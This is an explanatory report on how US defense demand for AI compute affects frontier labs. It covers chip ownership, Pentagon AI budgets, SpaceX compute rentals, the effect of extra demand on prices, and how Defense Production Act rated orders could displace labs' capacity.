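# How Defense Demand Affects Frontier AI Compute and the Independence of AI Labs

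## Who controls frontier compute and why armed forces want it

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These labs need more compute every year, and some of the largest own very little of the compute they use. Armed forces now run the same models on the same kinds of chips. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million people at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) had used the department's portal for commercial AI models.

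A government that wants compute can buy it, order suppliers to give the government priority, or use its control over land, permits and electricity to decide which data centers get built. These methods affect different companies in the supply chain. Because another company usually owns the chips a lab uses, the lab can lose capacity through an order or contract that doesn't name it.

### How labs use their chips

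Labs divide their compute among training, inference and research. In training, thousands of linked chips process a large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. In research, staff run many smaller experiments, including some on safety. Most AI chips can do all three, so chip time used to serve customers is not available for research.

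Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. The research institute Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts one of Google's TPUv7 chips at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak speed, and chips can compare differently on real workloads.

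OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its capacity over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that this capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, research and development had taken the larger share. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute that year, and Epoch AI found that most of it paid for work other than the final training runs of released models, chiefly experiments. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, with far smaller budgets, showed the same pattern. These are spending figures, and the share of actual computation may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than long training runs do.

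The split matters when chips run short because a lab can postpone an experiment more easily than it can turn away paying customers. It also cannot always move chips between jobs. Cloud companies sell access to the labs' models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may have no operational control over the chips that serve those customers. How analysts count that capacity can change a lab's estimated total by roughly 10 to 25%.

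### Who owns the chips

The supply chain begins with chip designers such as Nvidia. Contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make the chips. Data center owners buy and install them, and compute providers, often the same companies, rent out the capacity. Labs use it to train and run models, and users pay for the answers.

Ownership is concentrated in the middle of this chain. Nvidia discloses that about half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI uses these disclosures in its estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google, the largest owner, holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's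 *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Hyperscalers are still adding to these holdings. Their capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion over the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch AI's estimates of what the largest labs used in December 2025 look quite different from a list of owners:

| Lab | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main owner of the chips |
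|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX, its parent |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order is uncertain. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide chips between their labs and other uses, such as advertising, search and Google's cloud rentals.

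Much of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that the top labs together probably used less than half. A military buyer could therefore, in principle, find capacity without displacing a lab. But the share outside the labs is shrinking. World capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), while the biggest labs have grown faster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

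Several companies hold more than one position in the chain. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents capacity to other labs, runs its own frontier lab and sells its Gemini models to the Pentagon. Amazon designs chips and rents them to Anthropic, in which it has also invested. SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity in the data centers where it trains its own Grok models, according to SpaceX's stock prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026).

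*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main suppliers, and that each is also a competitor, an investor and a customer. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs." Anthropic has software that moves work among four makes of chip, which reduces its reliance on any one cloud. It has also begun a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the compute, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Such leases would make Anthropic less dependent on its rivals but expose it more directly to whoever grants the permits and grid connections.

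### What armed forces do with large models

Much of the military's AI use is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal for writing, research and similar tasks on its unclassified network. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that about 500,000 people use it nearly every day. At the start of the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI. A newer pilot uses AI in handling secrets, including decisions about which documents to classify or declassify (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

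Models also support combat operations. The Maven Smart System is a command platform that combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web and helps officers choose targets. Its tools include large language models from OpenAI and other labs. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that US forces have used Maven for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and lists recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity and intelligence among the other military uses of AI.

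Nearly all of this is inference, so it competes more directly with the labs' civilian customers than with their training runs. The number of users is a poor guide to how much compute it takes. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that GenAI.mil gave programs no direct access to the models and could not work inside an email inbox, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a commercial product. If the Pentagon closes that gap, each user will probably consume far more compute. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, already expects a shortage. "We don't have the capacity," he said in September, adding that industry had the same problem. He urged the department to pick models no larger than each task requires.

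### Why the military depends on commercial suppliers

During the Second World War, US planners allocated scarce materials and set prices for the firms that made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly handed development to industry and let its own technical capacity shrink. Defense budgets fell after the Cold War, and the industry consolidated into a few dominant firms. Toh and Mullins treat the military's reliance on AI companies as the latest stage of this history.

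AI companies, however, depend less on the military than traditional defense contractors do. A contractor that builds fighter aircraft works to a military specification, often with government development money, and has few other buyers, so it and the Pentagon depend equally on each other. Commercial industry, by contrast, pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses (Bowne, 2023, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*). Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, months after the Pentagon had moved to shut it out of military supply. A company with that much civilian revenue can survive losing a military contract, provided the loss does not frighten its other customers or its suppliers.

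Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of many sizes and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer. The main deterrent was its contract law, with its fixed requirements and rules unfamiliar to commercial sellers. They preferred contracts that they could negotiate quickly and revise as the product changed. Bowne finished this work in February 2023, before the frontier labs had become major military suppliers, so the findings apply more to AI companies in general than to those labs.

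The Pentagon mostly rents AI, which limits its control. Public money paid for the development of the Maven Smart System, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. Palantir took over the work after Google left an earlier stage of the project in 2018 because its employees protested. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September 2026 that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. The Pentagon now uses several, which protects it if one lab fails or refuses, though the labs may still depend on the same few cloud providers.

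### Classified capacity

Classified work cannot run in an ordinary commercial data center. The Pentagon keeps separate networks for unclassified, secret and top secret material, and stricter compartments for special access programs. It plans to put frontier models on all of them. Each network needs its own equipment, cut off from the public internet, in buildings the government has inspected and accredited, run by staff with security clearances. Officials call the most protected rooms sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs.

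Few companies can offer such space. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest labs, announced that it would run its cloud inside SCIFs for US intelligence and defense agencies. Its partner, the contractor Leidos, handles accreditation and security design. Constantin (2026) judged in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that clearance, not chip supply, held such projects back. Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon's cloud division had opened a separate cloud for companies that do secret-level work a month before CoreWeave's announcement, and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits.

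Constantin and Stanley are describing different markets, which is why they seem to disagree about whether chips are scarce. A buyer of ordinary inference competes with other customers for chips and power. A buyer of classified inference must also wait for an accredited room, called a SCIF, and idle chips in a commercial data center don't shorten that wait. Once a provider has installed chips in a SCIF, it cannot rent them to a civilian lab when demand is low, because the lab's staff and data cannot enter. Classified demand therefore makes chips unavailable to other customers for long periods, even when the military leaves some of them idle.

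Commercial data centers that share space with military work also risk being attacked. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Iranian state media linked the attack to suspected US military work there, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The US government's July 2025 AI plan called for high-security standards for data centers used for military and intelligence work, but as of June 2026 the government had not produced them.

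### How a state obtains capacity, and what independence means

Armed forces most often buy access. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Sellers are free, at least formally, to decline or ask for different terms.

The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, removes much of a supplier's freedom to choose which customers to serve first. It lets the government issue rated orders, which a supplier must generally accept and fill before its other orders. The government could send such an order to a cloud company and displace an AI lab's computing capacity without dealing with the lab.

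Control over land and power works more slowly because it influences which data centers get built. The American Security Project calls electricity the main limit on construction and cites an estimate that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. The military also owns land. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that a US Army request for ideas brought in 200 proposals and that the Army is going ahead with data centers.

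The state can also formally designate a supplier a supply chain risk, meaning that the company endangers government systems. Agencies can then exclude its products from their own systems and those of their contractors. Exclusion gives the state no compute, but the threat of it can make a lab more willing to accept the state's terms.

How far these powers constrain a lab depends on its independence. Independence here means three separate abilities that a lab can use without losing what it needs to operate: choosing its customers, limiting what they do with its models, and setting its own research budget. Google chose its customers when it left Project Maven in 2018 and again when it put Gemini on GenAI.mil. Labs limit what customers do through usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid particular applications. The Pentagon prefers an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use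 a model for anything the law permits. A lab's control over its research budget depends on how much revenue and compute it has left after meeting its commitments to customers and suppliers.

A lab can have one of these abilities and lack another. Anthropic held to its usage restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Google DeepMind does not have to rent chips from a competitor, but its parent company decides how to divide its chips among research, advertising, search and cloud customers.

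## How much compute defense buyers take and what that does to prices

The Pentagon has asked for far more compute than Congress has paid for. Its request for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on October 1, 2026, would make it nearly as large a buyer of AI chips as a frontier lab. Most of that money depends on a bill that senior Republicans no longer expect to pass. The armed forces' current compute use is harder to measure, but they probably spend far less on it than the labs do. Military demand could still affect prices, because suppliers can't add capacity quickly and long contracts keep much of the existing capacity off the market.

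### The 2027 request

The largest item is the AI Arsenal initiative, at $29.5 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the money would pay for hardened data centers at several sites, all accredited as SCIFs for classified work, and a first fleet of AI chips and supercomputers to go in them. The government would own them. A Pentagon official told the outlet that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, so some of this demand is not strictly military.

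The Pentagon also wants $4.2 billion for its Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure program, which had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. If the two items don't overlap, they total $33.7 billion. VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem* gives $46 billion for the pair. The Indonesian outlet got that figure through RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and it exceeds the sum by more than $12 billion, so it is best treated as an upper limit.

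The source of the money matters more than these differences. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding through Congress's regular annual bills and another $350 billion in mandatory funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. AI Arsenal relies on the mandatory funding, and the sovereign infrastructure program has no discretionary money. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" accounts for $102.5 billion of the $350 billion, second only to the defense industrial base.

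### What Congress has been willing to fund

By June 2026, two leading Senate appropriators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that the reconciliation bill would pass, according to Insinna's *'Not an option'* (2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen." Rogers added that any smaller version would have to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

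The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* reports that appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request, about a fifth of it, into their regular bill. That includes $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. The summary's opening list of priorities includes munitions, drones and shipbuilding but not AI computing. The bill may include smaller sums for compute, but a compute program three times the size of the Golden Dome transfer would probably have been listed.

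Money already enacted offers little more. Congress gave the Pentagon $838.7 billion in discretionary funds for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. The Pentagon buys most of its AI command software from its operations and maintenance budget, which also pays for training and flight hours. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the Iran war drained those accounts. In June, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, $67.1 billion of it for defense, but set nothing aside for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy," with no breakdown. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledges that the company would benefit from such funding.

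Rented compute is also a recurring service, so the Pentagon would probably pay for it from the same accounts. Renting would let the Pentagon get capacity without the reconciliation bill, but the rent would compete with fuel and training for funding.

### Defense demand beside the labs' spending

There is no public figure for the Pentagon's total use of AI compute. The table below compares several rough estimates with the hyperscalers' capital spending, which was on course for $770 billion in 2026. That total includes some ordinary cloud equipment and excludes providers such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. Rent is also not directly comparable to capital spending, so the percentages indicate only scale.

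| Buyer or program | Dollars a year | Share of $770 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, at an assumed $30 a month for each of 1.7 million users | $0.6 billion | 0.1% |
| A Pentagon rental from SpaceX, at an assumed $3 billion a year | $3 billion | 0.4% |
| AI Arsenal, spread over three years | $9.8 billion | 1.3% |
| AI Arsenal, all in one year | $29.5 billion | 3.8% |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | just under $40 billion | 5% |

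The three-year row is more realistic for AI Arsenal, because Congress normally gives the Pentagon three years to commit procurement money and five to commit construction money. Without the reconciliation money, defense demand is probably below 0.5% of this market. With that money, it would be 1 to 4%, or about 6% if the $46 billion figure were right and the Pentagon spent it all in a year.

Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than AI Arsenal would in a typical year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the main figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 in preparation for selling stock. In those six months, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure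 for research and development.

### SpaceX as landlord to its rivals

SpaceX became a large compute provider in the spring of 2026, a few months after acquiring xAI, which develops the Grok models. In early May Anthropic agreed to use more than 300 megawatts at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and it later extended the deal to a second facility, Colossus II, according to Verdict. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months while the capacity came online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds that either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

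A second contract followed within weeks, in which Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to provide the promised Nvidia chips by September 30. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so its decision to rent from a competitor suggests that capacity was very short. Later in June, SpaceX agreed to supply Reflection, an open-source AI startup in which Nvidia had invested $800 million, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

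At full rates, Google and Anthropic together pay SpaceX $2.17 billion a month. That is about $26 billion a year, close to the entire AI Arsenal request.

The Anthropic contract also gives a rough market price. The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO* reports that the contract covers 325,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic pays about $3,850 a month for each chip, or a little over $5 an hour, including the building and power. At that price, $3 billion a year would rent about 65,000 chips, a fifth of what Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

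On July 17, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that SpaceX was negotiating to provide the Pentagon with data center capacity worth billions of dollars. The users would include the National Security Agency and service members who use AI in their daily work, according to ExecutiveBiz's *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity*. Rooprai's summary of the report for Reuters said that SpaceX staff had discussed charging less than CoreWeave and similar companies. The talks could still end without a deal, and Reuters could not confirm them.

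As of early December 2026, it was not publicly known whether the compute talks had led to a signed contract or broken down. SpaceX has other large military contracts that are easy to mistake for a compute deal. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* describes two awards from the US Space Force, one of $2.29 billion for satellite communications and one of $4.16 billion for tracking aircraft. Both date from May, two months before the report of the compute talks.

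If the Pentagon did sign, the effect on Anthropic and Google would depend on where SpaceX found the chips. It could install more, use some of those that train Grok, or give a tenant notice. The 90-day clause makes it legally simple to remove Anthropic, but Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, so doing so would make little commercial sense unless the Pentagon matched that rate per chip. If SpaceX expects to win customers by cutting prices, it probably also expects to have spare capacity. An order with legal priority over other buyers would take the choice away from SpaceX.

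The clause is a risk for SpaceX too. Customers could leave if they found cheaper compute, which would make the rental income temporary (Fortune, 2026). A government customer on a long contract would therefore be attractive to SpaceX, even at a lower price.

### How a new buyer changes the price

Economists use a simple formula to estimate the short-run effect of extra demand:

**percentage price rise = demand shift as a percentage of the market ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

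The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which existing buyers reduce their purchases in response to the same increase, written here as a positive number. The formula works because the price rises until extra supply and reduced purchases by existing buyers together provide the compute the new buyer wants.

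Suppose the armed forces want an extra 2% of the market, the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5. The price then rises by 2 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 3.3%. At that price, sellers provide an extra 0.33% of the market and other buyers give up 1.67%. About five sixths of the armed forces' new compute therefore comes from other customers, even though the price rises only slightly. Economists call this crowding out, meaning a fall in private use of a resource because government demand takes it or raises its price.

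The result depends heavily on the elasticities, which are assumptions here. All three cases below use the same 2% shift.

| Case | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise | Share taken from other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.3% | 83% |
| Other buyers are reluctant to cut back | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 67% |
| Suppliers have had time to build | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 20% |

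A lab that has to economize on compute will probably cut research before it cuts service to customers. Anthropic's cost of serving customers was about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so a 3.3% rise in that cost would amount to half a percent of revenue, which is no reason to turn customers away. Research compute cost four times as much as serving customers and earns nothing right away. These figures don't show how much of the cut would fall on safety research.

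The labs' own growth matters far more than defense demand of this size. World AI capacity has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which adds 2% in roughly six days, and Anthropic's compute spending has grown even faster. A military order for 2% of capacity would add to a shortage that the labs' customers were already causing.

### Why supply responds slowly

A low supply elasticity is reasonable over a few months because a provider needs chips, power and a finished building before it can sell compute. New chip factories take years to build, and chips also need specialized memory and packaging, which are also in short supply. Data centers take a year or more to build, and a large grid connection can take longer. A large share of planned data centers is already stalled, which suggests that money alone does not solve these problems.

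Google's contract with SpaceX is an example of a fast response. The companies disclosed it in early June, and the full fee began in October. SpaceX already had sites and power but still needed up to four months to provide the chips. A buyer who has to build a site from scratch needs far longer.

Some supply can appear sooner because owners can rent out chips they had been using themselves. In July, Fortune relayed reports that Meta was discussing leasing compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. Such a lease adds compute to the rental market but doesn't increase the world's total number of chips, so Meta would have less compute for its own work.

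A rental takes chips that are already running, whereas AI Arsenal would compete with the hyperscalers for new chips, electrical equipment and construction crews. Labs would therefore notice its effect later, as higher prices or delays in their providers' new data centers. If the Pentagon put some of these facilities on military bases, it would compete less for private sites but just as much for chips.

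### Which labs long contracts protect

The price formula treats compute as one market in which everyone pays the current price. In practice, labs reserve much of their capacity years ahead. Suppose long-term fixed-price contracts cover 80% of the market. A military purchase equal to 2% of all compute is then 10% of what remains for sale. With the same elasticities, the price of that remaining compute rises by nearly 17%, while labs with fixed-price contracts pay nothing extra. Companies that rent by the hour or whose contracts are about to expire bear most of the cost. The price would rise less if contract holders sublet their unused chips.

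Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases. At least $389.9 billion of that is with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, and Anthropic has further deals with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Chip leases bring the commitments to as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion and expects Anthropic to need more.

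These contracts make it less likely that a new buyer could outbid Anthropic for capacity, but it is less clear how far they protect it from higher prices. A contract for a set number of chips at a set price gives full protection, while a promise to spend a set sum only guarantees the provider its revenue. Kahn's figures are in dollars, so they don't show which kind Anthropic has. The SpaceX contract offers less security than its three-year term suggests, because SpaceX could give 90 days' notice and ask for more money if market prices rose.

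Long contracts create the opposite risk when demand falls. Anthropic owes much of the $475 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. In June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future purchases, a little over 2% of what Anthropic had committed to its cloud providers. Anthropic has started offering lower prices to customers who accept fixed minimum payments over several years. It also has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, which could help cover a shortfall. If defense orders helped push up prices when a lab signed its contracts, the lab would keep paying those prices after the military had built its own data centers and stopped renting.

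Higher rental prices also affect labs whose parent companies own chips, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, though less than other labs. As prices rise, the parent gives up more income by leaving chips with its lab instead of renting them out. Meta's talks with Anthropic suggest that at least one parent has considered renting them out.

### When defense orders finance new capacity

Defense orders can also increase supply, and the early integrated circuit is the classic example. In 1962 these chips were expensive and unproven, and almost no civilian company wanted them. The government paid the high price because the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft needed small, light computers. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) recorded what happened to the US market.

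| Year | US output | Average price per circuit | Share bought for defense and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

These figures imply that output rose from about 80,000 circuits to more than 130 million. Government spending grew nearly thirtyfold over the period, but the government's share fell because civilian demand grew faster. Manufacturers learned to make circuits more cheaply and reliably as they produced more of them, and early government orders paid for that experience. Those orders did not initially take supply from civilian buyers, who had not been buying circuits.

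A frontier lab is in a very different position from a civilian electronics company in 1962, when the government was the whole market for a product that nobody else would finance. AI Arsenal would be 1 to 4% of a market that already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. Chip designers and data center builders will gain most of their experience from commercial orders, whether or not the Pentagon buys from them.

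*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, provides broader evidence on whether government funding for research and development raises or lowers what private companies spend on it. The study uses data on 26 industries in 26 OECD countries over 23 years, and a second dataset on French companies. Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, so simply comparing government funding with private spending would mislead. The study therefore uses changes in national defense research budgets, which depend largely on military and political events. It uses each industry's usual share of defense research to predict how much that industry would gain from a budget change, and then examines private spending.

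The study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend about 5 to 6% more of their own money on research. Research employment also rose, so the extra spending did not simply raise the pay of existing scientists. Private research in the same industry increased in other countries too, and productivity improved.

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Austan Goolsbee, 1998) reached a less favorable conclusion. It found that federal research spending had raised the pay of US scientists and engineers, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Because their number can't grow quickly, part of the public money went into higher salaries, which companies without federal funding also had to pay. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring this effect could make research policy look 30 to 50% more effective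 than it was. The two studies are compatible, since government money can draw in private investment on average and still raise the price of an input whose supply is hard to expand.

For compute, Goolsbee's mechanism is probably the better guide to the first year or two, because the supply of chips and power is at least as hard to expand in that time as a scientific workforce. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen measured research spending, but a lab can spend more on compute without getting more chips. Their average also covers industries such as aerospace, where the government paid companies to develop technology they could later use in other products, whereas AI Arsenal would mainly buy finished equipment. Neither study examined a government and private companies competing for the same data centers.

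Defense money would increase supply most if it went to the bottlenecks. The mandatory request includes $23.6 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, which would help companies expand domestic production of several critical goods, including some microelectronics. Another $20 billion would support loans by the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. Little of this money is specifically for AI chips, and it depends on the same stalled bill as AI Arsenal. A long Pentagon lease could also help a smaller compute provider borrow money to build. SpaceX needs this help less because it raised $75 billion by selling stock in June.

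Labs would benefit only if they could use what the military paid for. An expanded power supply or chip packaging plant can serve civilian customers after the defense order is filled, as the circuit factories did in the 1960s, but labs can't use chips installed inside an accredited SCIF.

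## How priority ratings would move a military order to the front of the queue

A long contract stops other buyers from outbidding a lab for its chips, but it gives little protection against a rated order under the Defense Production Act. The supplier must fill a rated order first, at its ordinary price, even if it has already promised the capacity to a lab. There is no public record of the US government using this power to take AI compute from a lab. The power is in force as of early December 2026 and expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it.

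### Who can place a rated order

Title I of the act gives the president the power to issue rated orders, and presidents have delegated that power by type of resource. The Commerce Department handles most industrial materials and services. Its rules are in part 700 of title 15 of the federal regulations, available online as the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system for Commerce, updated parts of those rules in August 2024 with *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation*.

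The Pentagon's own share of the president's delegated power covers water resources, as the law firm Covington explains, so it rates orders for chips or computing under authority it receives from Commerce. It also needs a program determination, a formal finding that the program behind the order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), only the secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security can make this finding, each for programs in their own department. Private companies cannot start a rated order, but they must pass one on to their suppliers.

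Priority ratings have two levels. A DO rating, the ordinary level, puts an order ahead of all unrated orders. A DX rating, which the government reserves for programs of the highest national priority, puts an order ahead of DO orders as well. Orders at the same level rank equally, so a DO order for missiles has no automatic advantage over a DO order for computing.

A valid rated order must include the rating with a symbol for the program, a required delivery date, the signature or name of an authorized person, and a statement of the supplier's duties. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the wording of the statement, which begins "This is a rated order certified for national defense use." The delivery date must be specific, so "as soon as possible" does not qualify. Buyers may not use a rating to get more than they need or get it earlier than they need it.

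### When a supplier must accept

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For an emergency preparedness order, the government can shorten this to 12 hours if a disaster is expected or six hours if one has already occurred. A supplier that rejects an order must give its reasons in writing.

The supplier cannot charge more or set worse terms for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, so the Pentagon doesn't have to bid up the price to obtain capacity. Its order can still raise prices for everyone else, because the customers who lose their chips will look for replacements.

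A supplier cannot refuse a rated order because it conflicts with unrated customers' orders. If the supplier cannot meet the requested date even after delaying those customers, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must do the same when a new DO order would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted. A new DX order can displace an earlier DO order but not an earlier DX order.

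Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier may also refuse a rated order on a few other grounds, such as that the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or that it doesn't supply what was ordered. A cloud company with no accredited space for secret work could probably refuse an order for classified computing on the second ground, so a rating does little to relieve the shortage of such space.

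The exception that matters most to AI labs lets a company refuse rated orders for goods and services that it provides only for its own use, if it has filled no outside orders for them in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its output, that it sold in those two years, whichever is greater.

This exception probably gives more protection to labs whose parent companies own their chips than to labs that rent. Amazon and Microsoft sell computing, so they could not use the exception to keep rated orders away from the chips they rent to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google also sells computing, but it could argue that the chips it has reserved for Google DeepMind fall outside the share it sells. Meta would have the strongest claim if it had rented nothing out. A lease like the one it reportedly discussed with Anthropic would weaken that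 claim, because the leased computing would count as outside sales for two years. No court has applied the exception to AI chips, which owners can switch between internal and outside use far more easily than they can convert a factory.

### How the order moves through the schedule

A supplier must reschedule other work only as much as needed to meet the military order's delivery date. If it has enough spare or newly installed chips to deliver on time, no other customer has to wait. Otherwise, it must delay unrated customers, even those it has already begun serving.

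Two accepted orders at the same priority level can conflict if, for example, a power failure shuts down part of a data center. The supplier then gives precedence to the order with the earlier delivery date or, if the dates are the same, to the one it received first. Suppliers and buyers that cannot settle a conflict can ask Commerce for help.

The supplier must also use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order. A cloud company with a DO order could send a DO order to Nvidia for servers, and Nvidia would have to use that rating with its own US suppliers. The cloud company could also send a rated order for extra capacity to another provider, which might then displace a lab even though the Pentagon had never contacted that provider. The rules apply to transactions within the United States and its territories, so their effect is weaker at TSMC in Taiwan. A rating can change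 who gets Nvidia's available servers, but it does little to increase the number of chips TSMC makes.

A rated order for computing doesn't entitle a data center to more electricity. That requires a separate rating under the Energy Department's priority system for energy resources.

### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Under the act, a person who willfully breaks the rules can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The risk of prosecution matters more to a cloud company than the fine, which is trivial for a business of that size. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. A supplier that would suffer exceptional hardship may ask Commerce for an exception, but it must keep complying while it waits for an answer.

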